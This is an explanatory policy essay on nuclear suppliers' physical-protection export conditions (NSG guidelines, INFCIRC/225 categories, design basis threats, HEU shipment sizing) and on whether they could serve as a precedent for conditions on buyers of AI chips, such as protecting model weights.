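# Nuclear physical-protection requirements as a precedent for conditions on how AI recipients behave

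## Nuclear suppliers, their conditions and the question for AI

A country that buys a nuclear reactor or reactor fuel from abroad accepts conditions on the sale. Its government promises not to use them to make a bomb and lets international inspectors check. It also agrees to protect the material against theft, unauthorised use and sabotage, with barriers, guards, alarms and vetted staff. This duty, called physical protection, gives the supplier a say in the buyer's security even if all the fuel stays in the reactor for which it was sold. Governments that control the export of advanced AI chips could similarly ask buyers to guard the AI models they build or to develop them with care. The nuclear case is a precedent for such conditions, but how good a precedent depends on what physical protection is for.

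### Why suppliers attach conditions

Much of the technology used for nuclear power can also be used to make weapons. A plant that enriches uranium, raising its share of the fissile isotope U-235, can produce reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, bomb material. Reactors create plutonium in their fuel, and a reprocessing plant can extract it. An exporter cannot tell from an order for either kind of plant what the buyer intends to do with it, and those intentions may change with the next government.

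The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, made caution in nuclear supply a legal duty. Article III.2 allows its parties to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially made to process, use or produce it, to a state without nuclear weapons only if the material comes under safeguards. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that a state is not turning peaceful material into weapons. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Tropepi, 2026), delivered on behalf of today's suppliers, noted that the article does not cover technology, such as the design information for a reactor, or equipment with both nuclear and ordinary uses.

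India, which had not joined the treaty, exploded a nuclear device in 1974. According to the suppliers' own history, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the explosion proved that technology transferred for peaceful purposes could be misused. The main exporters began meeting in London in 1975 and published common guidelines in 1978.

Suppliers had a commercial reason to act together, because an exporter that asks for more than its rivals may lose the order. Fifteen states had already met in Vienna from 1971 to agree on what Article III.2 meant in practice "on a basis of fair commercial competition", according to a history in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) still presents its rules as a way to create a "level playing field". When members share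 the same minimum conditions, a buyer who dislikes them gains little by going to another member.

Suppliers seldom use the conditions to refuse a sale, and ordinary buyers can generally buy if they accept them. In the IAEA circular, the suppliers say that they have refused few NPT parties and that almost all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

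The exporters who first met in London now form the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which has 48 participating governments. They include the United States, Russia, China, France and Japan, as well as Iceland and Malta. When members consider an applicant, they ask whether it can supply the listed items or lies on their transit routes, whether it has legally based export controls, and whether it belongs to the NPT or an equivalent treaty and complies with it.

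The NSG has a large task but no formal secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna distributes the papers and keeps the record, Germany hosts the public website, and the United States runs the system for sharing information. The members meet in plenary once a year and decide by consensus, so one government can block a change to the guidelines. The group was inactive from 1978 to 1991, although its guidelines stayed in place.

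The guidelines could survive that long pause because each member government applies them itself. They are not binding in international law. Each member writes them into its own legislation and licensing practice, and a company that wants to export a reactor component applies to its own government for a licence. NSG members exchange information and consult one another, but the group takes no collective decisions on licence applications and has no mechanism for limiting supply. Governments therefore keep sovereignty over their trade, but the strictness of any condition depends on the official who handles the licence in each country.

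States outside the NSG have objected that it makes rules for them without their participation and deprives them of the benefits of nuclear technology. The members reply that the same rules bind them too. Most members lack a complete fuel cycle, import a great deal, and must make the same promises as any outsider when they buy. That answers the charge of a double standard better than the charge of exclusion, since only importers inside the group have a say in the rules. Six non-members, including India, Israel and Pakistan, have nonetheless declared that they will follow the guidelines. The declaration gives them no rights in the group, and the NSG does not verify it.

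### What the trigger list does

The NSG keeps two lists of goods. Its dual-use list covers items that have industrial uses as well as nuclear ones, and it describes them narrowly. One recent amendment changed the outlet temperatures at which the controls apply to turboexpanders, a type of gas-expansion machine. The trigger list covers things that someone has "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use:

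- nuclear material itself;
- reactors and their equipment, and non-nuclear materials for reactors, such as heavy water;
- plants and equipment for enrichment, reprocessing, uranium conversion, fuel fabrication and heavy-water production;
- the technology, including software, that goes with any of these.

The name "trigger list" dates from 1974, when the Vienna committee published its first list. Exporting a listed item "triggers" safeguards in the country that receives it. The NSG has since added further conditions for these exports. Before a supplier authorises a transfer, the recipient government must give a formal written assurance that excludes any nuclear explosive use. Under a 1992 decision, a recipient without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, not just on the imported item, though the members agreed an exception for India's civilian facilities in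 2008. If the recipient resells the item, it must pass the conditions on to the buyer. Physical protection is also one of the conditions, and it has a heading in the guidelines for the trigger list but not in those for dual-use goods.

Under the trigger list, a supplier that sells a reactor or an enrichment plant must ensure that safeguards cover the material the recipient produces, processes or uses in it, as well as the facility itself.

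Technical experts keep the list up to date. The NSG publishes agreed changes after each annual plenary and sends the IAEA a consolidated text every three years, most recently in April 2026.

### Three dangers at one reactor

Suppose a country imports fuel for a research reactor. These small reactors produce neutrons for science, training and making medical isotopes, and they don't generate electricity. Some run on highly enriched uranium (HEU), which contains 20% or more of the isotope U-235. Uranium at the upper end of that range is also bomb material. Three separate things can go wrong.

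The government itself may take the fuel for a weapon, as Iraq tried to do. According to NTI's *Iraq Nuclear Overview*, Iraqi scientists were ordered in August 1990, after the invasion of Kuwait, to recover HEU from research reactors that were supplied by France and Russia and under IAEA safeguards. The IAEA later estimated that the plan could have yielded about 25 kilograms, enough for one low-yield device by the end of 1991. Wartime bombing disrupted the work. Safeguards address this danger. Their objective, according to the IAEA, is to deter the spread of nuclear weapons by detecting misuse early. Their tools include on-site inspections, material accounting, surveillance and tamper-indicating seals (U.S. Department of Energy, 2021). These tools don't physically stop a government from opening its own reactor, but they make it likely that others will find out. Guards don't help in such a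 case because they answer to the government that gives the order.

Thieves may take the fuel against the government's will. In a milder example from Iraq, the armed group Islamic State reportedly seized about 40 kilograms of uranium compounds from a university in Mosul in July 2014. The IAEA judged the material low-grade and saw no significant risk in it, but could hardly have said the same of 40 kilograms of HEU. Physical protection is meant to prevent such thefts. Older IAEA guidance says it targets theft, unauthorised diversion and sabotage "by individuals or groups", which distinguishes it from safeguards against the state. Inspectors might discover a loss afterwards from the accounts, but preventing it requires fences and guards. The recipient and the supplier broadly agree on wanting to prevent theft, though they may disagree about how much to spend on it.

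The reactor may also have an accident. A pump fails or an operator makes a mistake, the fuel overheats, and radiation reaches the staff and people living nearby. Nobody has stolen or diverted anything, and the reactor was operating within its licence. Such accidents fall under nuclear safety, which the IAEA glossary of safety and security terms defines as achieving proper operating conditions, preventing accidents and mitigating their consequences. The people near the reactor suffer first, although fallout can cross borders.

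Safety and security partly overlap, and according to the glossary there is no exact distinction between them. Security concerns intentional acts, while safety concerns harm from radiation whatever its cause. A saboteur who wrecks a cooling system therefore creates both a security problem and a safety problem. The term "physical protection" is also imprecise. In the context of nuclear sites it often means the same as nuclear security, but some readers take it to exclude computer security, which matters for any comparison with software.

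### Four kinds of condition

Export conditions differ in what they require of the buyer, and four terms help distinguish them. A *diversion condition* forbids the recipient to let an exported item go to a prohibited user or place, or be used for a prohibited purpose. An example is the promise not to use imported fuel in a bomb. A *conduct condition* governs how a legitimate recipient runs its own activities, even when the item is where it should be and is used for its agreed purpose.

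Conduct conditions here are of two kinds. A *security condition* requires the recipient to protect what it was supplied, or anything it makes with it, from theft or unauthorised use. A *safety condition* requires the recipient to develop, test or deploy a technology so that its authorised use does not cause serious harm.

In form, physical protection is a conduct condition, specifically a security condition, because it deals with the recipient's buildings, staff and procedures. Its purpose, however, is to prevent diversion. The NSG's members explain in the IAEA circular that they require physical protection because it can help prevent the theft and illicit transfer of nuclear material. In 2002 they widened the scope of the guidelines to counter the diversion of exports to nuclear terrorism. Under the version in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic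 of Korea* (2016), suppliers should authorise a transfer only when they are satisfied that it will not lead to such diversion. A gang that steals HEU obtains something no supplier would have sold to it, so protection at the recipient's site enforces the supplier's own refusal to deal with the gang.

### The question for AI

AI chips are processors that quickly do the arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. A data centre is a building that houses these chips, often many thousands of them, with their power supply, cooling and networks. Training a model there produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

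Governments that control chip exports can refuse a sale, and the United States already attaches conditions to some of the sales it allows. Could suppliers also require the operator of a foreign data centre to protect its models from theft, or to develop and deploy them safely? The three dangers at a reactor have rough counterparts at a data centre.

| Condition | Research reactor with HEU fuel | Data centre with imported AI chips |
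|---|---|---|
| Diversion condition | The fuel must not go into a bomb. | The chips must not go to a forbidden user, such as a hostile army. |
| Security condition | The operator must guard the fuel against theft and sabotage. | The operator must protect model weights from theft by outsiders and by its own staff. |
| Safety condition | The operator must run the reactor so as to prevent accidents. | The operator must test and deploy models so that their authorised use does not cause serious harm. |

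The comparison between reactors and data centres is weakest in what a thief would want. A thief at a reactor would want the imported fuel, while a thief at a data centre may well want the model weights, which the operator made and the chip supplier never owned. Nuclear suppliers have faced a version of this problem, since their conditions already cover material that a recipient produces in an imported plant.

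A harder disagreement is over what the nuclear rule is a precedent for. Judged by its purpose, the rule gives suppliers a say only where a careless recipient could let dangerous goods fall into the wrong hands. That covers stolen weights fairly well, but not a model that causes harm while its rightful owner is using it as intended. Judged by its form, the rule shows that 48 governments have accepted a say for suppliers in how a sovereign buyer runs its facilities, which suggests that suppliers could also require safe development. The NSG's own practice better supports the reading by purpose. The 2016 guidelines call for physical protection across the trigger list, but they make a commitment to IAEA safety standards a criterion for supply only where the buyer wants enrichment or reprocessing technology. The buyer of an ordinary research reactor has to promise the supplier that it will guard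 the reactor, but the guidelines do not make the sale depend on a promise to run it safely.

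## What the guidelines require of recipients

The rule that a buyer must guard what it buys is in one short paragraph of the NSG's guidelines, paragraph 3 of Part 1, which governs the trigger list. American officials were working on the idea before India's test of May 1974. The rule addresses theft, whereas India's own government made the plutonium for its device, using a reactor from Canada and heavy water from the United States.

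### Where the clause came from

President Nixon decided in October 1973 that foreign buyers of American highly enriched uranium must have acceptable security measures in effect. The National Security Council Under Secretaries Committee then considered how to persuade other exporters to set similar terms, and in March 1974 it finished its *Action Plan for Implementing National Security Decision Memorandum 235*. The committee expected many countries to hold sizeable quantities of plutonium before long, and it called the need for adequate security throughout the world "pressing". It also hoped that equal terms among suppliers would protect American sales.

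The agencies could not agree on whose standard to promote. The Defense Department wanted the domestic rules of the Atomic Energy Commission, then the American nuclear regulator, as the minimum. The other agencies also preferred those rules but would accept the IAEA's recommendations as the minimum because that was better than no improvement. In *Memorandum NSC–U/DM–122*, the committee's chairman, Rush, warned Nixon in April that some suppliers would probably be reluctant to adopt everything the United States considered adequate.

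India's test made the plan more urgent and soon led to a forum for discussing it. About two weeks after the explosion, Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 255* (1974) listed physical-security guidelines first among the subjects for talks with other suppliers. By then, officials were worried about terrorists as well as governments. Two of them warned in a paper that July that "even subnational groups" might one day threaten the United States with nuclear violence, as quoted in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

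In November 1974 the United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, West Germany and the Soviet Union to confidential talks. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based on British archives, reproduces the five policies that the invitation listed for discussion. Physical protection was fourth. According to a summary of the British copy in NonProArchive's *Page 46 from FCO 66751* (2023), the Americans meant protection against theft, seizure or sabotage, and they left each supplier free to adopt stricter policies than the common ones.

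The recorded resistance came from France. Fred Iklé, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, took the list to Paris that month, and the U.S. Embassy Paris' *French Views on Coordination of Nuclear Export Policy* (1974) records the conversation. Iklé spoke of improving the IAEA's existing recommendations and of standards "perhaps verifiable by the IAEA". Bertrand Goldschmidt, head of international affairs at the French atomic energy commission, disliked nearly all of it. He objected that joint measures might publicise how countries protected their installations, that the IAEA could not keep such information secret, and that its inspectors would intrude on police work. He also doubted the threat, finding the concern "a bit James Bondish and unrealistic" and remarking that it might be easier to steal one of the 7,000 American nuclear weapons in Europe.

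France soon dropped its opposition to the principle. After the seven governments met in London in April 1975, Elliott and Lodal reported in *Follow-on Nuclear Suppliers Conference* that the governments generally agreed that suppliers should require adequate physical security as a condition of export. The serious disagreements were over enrichment and reprocessing plants, and over whether a buyer must put its entire nuclear programme under safeguards. The two officials' request for instructions for the September meeting, *Instructions to the U.S. Delegations to the Nuclear Suppliers' Conference*, did not list physical protection among the points still in dispute.

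The governments agreed more easily because the clause had become weaker. Between the April and June meetings, the Americans circulated a draft, the Verification Panel Working Group's *Discussion Paper on Safeguards and Export Controls*. It no longer included verification by the IAEA, but it was still firmer than the text that fifteen governments published in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978).

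| | American draft, 1975 | Published guidelines, 1978 | Guidelines since 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the export | Suppliers authorise a transfer only after the recipient formally assures them of protection. | Listed materials and facilities should be under effective protection. | As in 1978 |
| Source of the standard | The supplier's government must find it acceptable, and suppliers agree on a minimum. | Suppliers agree on the levels, taking account of international recommendations. | The levels should be consistent with IAEA recommendations. |
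| Role of the recipient | It promises to carry out the measures. | Its government is responsible for the measures and agrees on their level with the supplier. | As in 1978 |

The surviving American memoranda do not name the delegation that softened the draft, but Kissinger had promised France that the group would decide by consensus. The National Security Archive concludes that the suppliers therefore adopted only what all of them would accept. The seven discussed the measures in London on 18 and 19 June. According to NonProArchive's *Pages 13-18 from FCO 66754* (2023), the meeting was meant to set common rules and avoid unfair competition. They settled the guidelines in November, and Stewart finds that this 1975 version already included the physical-protection requirement. The members published the guidelines more than two years later, partly to dispel talk of a secret cartel.

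### What paragraph 3 asks for

Sub-paragraph (a) calls for effective physical protection of all nuclear materials and facilities on the trigger list "to prevent unauthorised use and handling". This wording covers both outsiders who break in and employees who steal material. It does not expressly mention sabotage, which the American draft had included, but in a later paragraph suppliers undertake to encourage plant designs that take account of the risk of terrorist attack.

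At their 2013 plenary in Prague, the members changed the standard for "effective" protection. Under the 1978 wording, the suppliers had agreed on the levels of protection themselves, and international recommendations were to be taken into account. Under the text in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Czech Republic* (2013), protection should be consistent with the relevant IAEA recommendations, in particular INFCIRC/225, the agency's main document on the subject.

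The amendment probably did little to change what suppliers asked for. *Physical Security Assurances for U.S. Nuclear Exports* (Shea, 1978) had already put before the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission a draft request that fellow suppliers confirm protection comparable to INFCIRC/225. But the amendment gave the IAEA's recommendations more weight in the text. Importing countries outside the NSG have no vote on its guidelines, but most of them belong to the IAEA. Suppliers can now ask for more when the IAEA revises its recommendations, without first negotiating a new level of protection among themselves. Sub-paragraph (a) does not settle whether a buyer under an older agreement must keep up with the revisions.

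Sub-paragraph (b) makes the recipient's government responsible for carrying out the protection measures, so that government hires the guards, vets the staff and answers for failures. The supplier has a say in the level of protection, on which the two governments should agree. This partly answers Goldschmidt's objection about the police, since no foreign official takes over any policing. It also means a supplier has most of its influence before delivery, while the buyer still wants something from it.

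Under sub-paragraph (c), which covers transport, the parties should define who is responsible for each shipment. Unlike a reactor site, which has one operator and one government, a cask of fuel in transit passes from one country's guards to another's, perhaps by ship or through a third country. Without a clear handover, each side may assume the other is guarding it.

The suppliers also gave themselves some duties. Under paragraph 13 they should exchange information on security, cooperate to protect material in transit and help recover stolen material. They should also encourage other states to join the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, the main treaty on the subject, and to apply INFCIRC/225. Most of this was in the 1975 draft, and Iklé had argued in Paris for pooling knowledge. These duties are easier to accept than paragraph 3 because they offer recipients help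 and attach no condition to a sale.

Since 2016 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has continued to revise Part 1, mainly to keep the lists up to date. Paragraph 3 still opens with the same words in the NSG's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), and the group describes its recent amendments as changes to the annexes.

### The criteria in Annex C

The suppliers set out physical measures such as fences and alarms in Annex C, the "Criteria for Levels of Physical Protection", rather than in paragraph 3. They sort nuclear material into three categories by type, quantity and enrichment, and set minimum protection features for each.

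Category III material, the least dangerous, needs only an area with controlled access. For Category II material, the operator must add a physical barrier with few entry points, and guards or electronic devices must keep the area under constant surveillance. Category I material, such as a large enough stock of HEU, must be kept in a highly protected area. Only people whose trustworthiness the authorities have checked may enter, and the guards must be in close communication with forces that can respond to an attack.

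Transport requirements rise in the same way. For all three categories, the sender, recipient and carrier make arrangements in advance, and for international shipments they agree on when, where and how to hand over responsibility. Category I shipments also travel under constant escort.

These are minimum features, so a supplier and a buyer could both accept the annex and still disagree about how many guards are enough, what weapons an attacker might bring or how quickly the response force must arrive. A paper from 1974 or 1975 in the British file on the American proposals had called for clear definitions in place of vague schemes, and had discussed physical protection among other points (NonProArchive, *Pages 43-46 from FCO 66751*, 2023). For physical protection, the suppliers defined the outline and left the detail to the two governments and the IAEA.

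Under the annex, suppliers should also ask each recipient to identify the agencies that ensure adequate protection and those that would coordinate the response if someone took or misused the material. The two governments should name contact points for transport and other shared concerns. This takes the recipient little effort and can expose a serious gap, because a government that cannot say who would lead the search for stolen HEU is not ready to receive it. However, neither paragraph 3 nor Annex C gives the supplier a right to inspect the recipient's protection measures.

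### How firm the condition is

The guidelines use "should" throughout, which suits a text that is not binding in international law, but they state some conditions more strictly than others. Suppliers should license exports only with an assurance against explosive use and, with narrow exceptions, only with safeguards. Paragraph 3, on physical protection, does not use "only". Under it, the material should be protected and the governments should agree on the level of protection, but the licence is not expressly conditional on that agreement.

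Paragraph 10 partly fills this gap. It bars exports that terrorists might obtain, even if the other paragraphs would allow them. An official who thinks a buyer's guards could not stop a determined gang therefore has grounds to refuse the export. But this test depends on the official's judgement of risk, so two governments can assess the same research reactor and reach different conclusions.

A supplier that finds the common terms too weak may add its own. In paragraph 4(e) of the 2016 text, which the IAEA circulated, the suppliers "reserve the right to apply additional conditions of supply" as national policy. The sentence appears under the heading on safeguards, but its wording does not limit it to safeguards. The Americans had offered the same freedom in 1974. Canada used it in its letter of January 1978, promising to follow the agreed principles and others it considered pertinent.

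Paragraph 4(e) makes the guidelines a minimum, leaving each supplier free to demand stricter protection, which works against the aim of equal terms for all suppliers. The Under Secretaries Committee had recognised in 1974 that the United States could lose some orders if buyers found its terms onerous. A government that demands more under 4(e) takes that risk alone, and it can do so most easily when it sells something the buyer cannot get elsewhere.

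### The stricter tier for enrichment and reprocessing

A careless or hostile owner is more dangerous at an enrichment or reprocessing plant than at most reactors. The 1978 guidelines called for restraint in selling such plants and for multinational ownership where possible, but paragraph 3 applied to them much as it did to other exports. The American draft of 1975 had gone further, in that a supplier judging whether a plant was fit to handle weapons-usable material would have considered whether it needed more stringent security than usual.

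In 2011 the members replaced the paragraphs on sensitive exports with a stricter tier of requirements, published that July in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/254/Rev.10/Part 1* (2011). Suppliers should not authorise the transfer of an enrichment or reprocessing plant, or of equipment or technology for one, unless the recipient meets six criteria. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines for the export of sensitive technologies* (2011) called the first criterion, NPT membership, the key amendment. The others include good standing with IAEA inspectors, effective export controls and an agreement between the supplier's and recipient's governments.

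Under criterion 6(a)(v), the recipient must have committed to the supplier to apply mutually agreed physical-protection standards based on current international guidelines. Paragraph 3 is similar in substance, but under this criterion the supplier should refuse the sale if the recipient has not made the commitment.

Under paragraph 7(f), which applies only to enrichment, suppliers should go further and satisfy themselves that the recipient has security arrangements "equivalent or superior to their own". The standard is the supplier's practice at home, so a supplier with lax security can ask for little. The supplier must also assess the arrangements actually in place, whereas paragraph 3 calls only for agreement on levels of protection. The arrangements must protect technology as well as buildings, but they only have to prevent uses and transfers that break the recipient country's own laws.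 Paragraph 7(f) therefore addresses theft and disloyal staff, but not a government that changes the law to permit what it wants to do.

The suppliers also try to limit how much sensitive know-how a recipient has to protect from theft. For established enrichment methods, they should avoid sharing design and manufacturing know-how as far as practicable, and should supply the plant on terms that prevent the recipient from copying it.

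Criterion 6(a)(vi), by contrast, is a safety condition in the strict sense. It requires the recipient to have committed itself to the IAEA's safety standards and to adhere to accepted international safety conventions. It is the closest thing in Part 1 to a precedent for safety conditions on AI.

The members' reason for including 6(a)(vi) is not clear, because the guidelines don't explain it. Its date might suggest that the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011 prompted it, but the rest of the list is about stopping the spread of weapons. The wording suggests a general test of whether the buyer is a responsible nuclear state. Under 6(a)(v), the recipient makes its promise "to the supplier" and the two sides agree on the standards, whereas 6(a)(vi) requires neither and doesn't mention the plant for sale. A government can satisfy 6(a)(vi) with commitments it made years earlier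 for other reasons.

Elsewhere in the guidelines, safety tends to be a reason to supply. A supplier may make an exception for a state without full safeguards if the transfer is essential to run an existing facility safely and that facility is under safeguards. Suppliers of enrichment plants should share the information needed to run them safely, but withhold the technology that would let the buyer build another. In these cases the members treat safety as something they owe the recipient, and they would defeat their own purpose if they withheld parts or information until the recipient's safety improved.

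### When members are the buyers

NSG members cared from the start about the rule that they make the same promises as other buyers when they import. Before the September 1975 meeting, Britain wanted guidelines that would not affect its status as a nuclear-weapon state or burden its nuclear industry, since, as Stewart notes, it was a customer as well as a supplier. Paragraph 1 therefore applies the main conditions to exports to states without nuclear weapons. But in Annex C the members extended the rule on agreed protection levels to all states, so Britain and France have to guard imported material too.

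In July 1978, Shea circulated a draft cable instructing American embassies to ask ten fellow suppliers, as well as Australia, for written confirmation that they would protect American exports, and any nuclear material used in or produced with them, at a level comparable to INFCIRC/225. The drafters based the request on obligations that both sides had accepted under the guidelines, hoping this would cause less offence than a demand based on a new American law.

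The British embassy had already asked whether the United States, which had proposed the clause, would make the same promise. The United States was ready to give an unequivocal assurance for Category I material but not yet for Categories II and III, because its regulator did not expect to be able to require full compliance from American companies until about early 1979. Until then, if an American importer did not meet the requirements and refused to improve, the United States would tell the exporting country, which could withhold the shipment.

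Exports made before the new law caused a sharper dispute. The regulator's commissioners wanted partners to promise in writing that they would also protect the Category I material in those earlier deliveries. The State Department objected that the law did not require this and that recipients were particularly sensitive to "unilateral escalation" of American requirements. As a compromise, Shea's staff proposed that embassies ask for spoken confirmation that the older material was already protected at the INFCIRC/225 level. American diplomats were unwilling to reopen the terms of a completed sale, even with close allies that were thought to meet the standard.

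## The IAEA standard behind the requirement

Annex C gives suppliers and buyers an outline, and INFCIRC/225, one of the IAEA's information circulars, provides much of the detail. The current version is the fifth revision, the 57-page *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011). The IAEA wrote it for governments and their regulators, who decide how to turn the recommendations into rules for the companies and institutes that run nuclear sites.

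The IAEA's recommendations do not bind its members. In the preface to the 1989 edition of *The Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, Director General Hans Blix wrote that responsibility for protecting nuclear material rests entirely with each government, but that it is "not a matter of indifference to other States" whether a government meets that responsibility. Suppliers rely on the same reasoning when they make protection a condition of sale.

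### How the standard sorts nuclear material

A regulator deciding how well to guard a site against theft first asks what nuclear material is there and how much. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Appendix M to Part 110*, part of the American export rules, reproduces the IAEA's table for classifying material this way.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, unirradiated | At least 2 kg | Over 500 g and under 2 kg | Over 15 g and up to 500 g |
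| U-235 in unirradiated uranium enriched to 20% or more | At least 5 kg | Over 1 kg and under 5 kg | Over 15 g and up to 1 kg |
| U-235 in unirradiated uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% | None | At least 10 kg | Over 1 kg and under 10 kg |
| U-235 in unirradiated uranium enriched above natural but below 10% | None | None | At least 10 kg |
| Uranium-233, unirradiated | At least 2 kg | Over 500 g and under 2 kg | Over 15 g and up to 500 g |
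| Irradiated fuel made from natural or depleted uranium, thorium, or fuel with less than 10% fissile content | None | Any such fuel | None |

The uranium limits count only the U-235. It takes about 25 kg of uranium enriched to 20% to contain 5 kg of U-235, but only 5.4 kg enriched to 93%, so a thief would have much less to carry at the higher enrichment. Uranium enriched to less than 20% does not reach Category I in any quantity, because a bomb-maker would first have to enrich it further. The table treats uranium-233, a fissile isotope that reactors make from thorium, like plutonium.

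Radiation from used fuel helps protect it from theft. If the dose rate one metre away exceeds one gray per hour, a thief without shielding could receive a fatal dose within hours. A state may therefore lower fuel this radioactive by one category if it was in Category I or II when fresh. Matter (2010), in *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*, a presentation from the American laboratory Sandia, noted that Revision 5 adds a caution about this reduction, since the radiation may not deter attackers who are willing to die.

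The table applies what the IAEA calls the graded approach. A state matches protection to the threat, to how attractive the material is and to the harm that could follow, so it spends less on guarding a few grams of plutonium than on guarding a bomb's worth.

The same table would give poor guidance on sabotage. Fresh fuel for an ordinary power reactor is in Category III at most, yet an attack on the reactor could spread radiation over a wide area. Governments could not agree on a second table for sabotage. According to Matter, Revision 5 instead leaves each state to define which radiological consequences it finds unacceptable and to set protection levels accordingly.

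### What each category demands

Revision 5 describes the measures for each category in more detail than Annex C does. The requirements are cumulative, so an operator with Category I material must also meet the requirements for the lower categories.

| Category | In use and storage | In transport |
|---|---|---|
| III | Keep the material in an area with controlled access, and be able to detect an intrusion and respond to it. | Make arrangements in advance with the carrier and receiver, and use locks and seals where practicable. |
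| II | Keep it inside a protected area with a barrier, intrusion sensors, searches at the entrance and round-the-clock guards. | Use closed and locked vehicles where practicable, and search them before loading. |
| I | Keep it in an inner area within the protected area, with a further barrier and constant surveillance of anyone inside. | Send guards with the shipment, and track it from a control centre that can call for help. |

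The nested areas illustrate defence in depth, the principle that an adversary should have to overcome several layers of protection of different kinds. To steal HEU from a strongroom, a thief has to pass a fence with sensors, a guarded entrance, a second barrier and the strongroom itself. If all the layers were electronic, one power failure could disable them all. Staff checks and a rule that nobody works alone beside the material add protection against employees, who may hold keys to every door.

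Protection systems combine detection, delay and response, and the barriers only help if guards respond in time. If guards need ten minutes to reach a vault after the first alarm, the barriers beyond the sensor must delay attackers for longer than that. A thick wall in front of the first sensor adds little, because attackers can work through it before any alarm alerts the guards.

### The attacker a facility must defeat

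How long a barrier holds depends on who is attacking it, so a state writes a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that an operator's protection must be able to defeat. It may cover their number, weapons, tools, vehicles and knowledge, and whether an employee is helping them. According to Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, INFCIRC/225 first included the concept in its fourth revision, in 1999.

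Police, intelligence agencies and other authorities first assess which groups might attack and what they could do. The government then decides which of those capabilities the operator must defeat and which it will deal with itself. The operator designs its defences to meet the resulting threat description and tests them, for example in exercises where a mock attack force tries to reach the target. When the threat changes, the government should revise the description and the operator should recheck its defences.

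Revision 5 calls for a design basis threat for Category I material and for sites where sabotage could have severe radiological consequences. For other material and sites, a state may use a more general threat assessment.

Because each state writes its own description of the attackers it plans for, two states can follow the same recommendations and end up with very different defences. One may plan for four men with rifles, and another for a dozen with explosives and help from an insider. Governments usually keep these descriptions secret, with good reason, but this makes it harder for a supplier to tell whether a state's defences are light because the threat is small or because the state has done too little. *IAEA Nuclear Security Recommendations (INFCIRC/225)*, by Bunn, Holgate and colleagues, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, proposed a partial remedy in which each state's description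 would include every capability that adversaries have already demonstrated in the country or its region, as well as plausible ones that nobody has yet used.

States also choose whether to prescribe equipment, such as a certain kind of fence, or to set a result and let the operator decide how to achieve it. Lackner, in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*, reported that many regulators follow the "spirit" of the text but not every word. She found this particularly common among states with advanced nuclear programmes, some of which regulate mainly by results. Their protection may be better than the text recommends, but a supplier cannot confirm that by checking the recommendations one by one.

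The IAEA has no authority to settle such differences. In the 1989 text it said it was not responsible for supervising a state's protection system and offered advice only when a state asked. It also expected particular facilities' designs to depart from the recommendations where circumstances required it.

### A shipment just below the limit

The category limits affect how exporters pack their goods, such as fuel for Belgium's BR2 research reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *ALARA Logistics, LLC* (2022) gave notice of an application to export up to 113.2 kg of uranium enriched to at most 93.2%, containing up to 105.4 kg of U-235. The fuel was to travel as 255 assemblies, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US to export HEU fuel for the BR2 reactor in Belgium*. Dividing 105.4 kg by 255 gives about 0.413 kg of U-235 per assembly.

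For transport, Revision 5 bases the category on the total nuclear material on one vehicle or vessel, so the category depends on how many assemblies travel together.

| Assemblies per shipment | U-235 per shipment | Category | Shipments needed for 255 assemblies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 kg | III | 128 |
| 12 | 4.96 kg | II | 22 |
| 13 | 5.37 kg | I | 20 |
| 255 | 105.4 kg | I | 1 |

The thirteenth assembly adds about 8% to the load but moves the whole shipment into Category I, the strictest category, so an exporter has a good reason to stop at 12. Shipments of 13 and 255 assemblies both fall in Category I, so an exporter already paying for that level of protection may prefer to send a large load.

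The plan for BR2's previous licence fits the first strategy. In 2016 the operator sought 325 assemblies containing 134.2 kg of U-235. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States to export HEU fuel for Belgium's BR-2 reactor* (2016) reported that they would travel in shipments of up to 5 kg over six years. If the 5 kg referred to U-235, each shipment could hold twelve assemblies and the exporter would need 28 shipments. If it referred to all the uranium, each could hold eleven and the exporter would need 30. Either way, each shipment would stay in Category II.

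Physics Today's *US approves large export of bomb-grade uranium* (2017) also reported that the exporter planned multiple shipments. It applied the 5 kg limit to each assembly, but an assembly holds less than half a kilogram of uranium, so the limit almost certainly applied to each shipment. None of these accounts gives the category limit as the reason for the plan, though the shipment limit closely matches it. They also don't list the deliveries, and the notice for the 2022 application gives no batch size, so it remains unconfirmed how the uranium was actually divided into shipments under either licence.

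A security benefit of small loads is that a successful thief gets less. A shipment of twelve assemblies contains about 5.3 kg of uranium. Experts cited by Physics Today put the amount needed for a sophisticated weapon as low as 12 kg, which a thief would need three such shipments to get. But 22 journeys give thieves more opportunities than one, and each may have fewer guards. Revision 5 also advises keeping the total time in transport short.

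Splitting the shipments may not lower the category at the reactor. If a second batch of twelve arrives before the operator has used the first, the store holds nearly 10 kg of U-235 and belongs in Category I. The operator could avoid this only by keeping very little fresh fuel on site.

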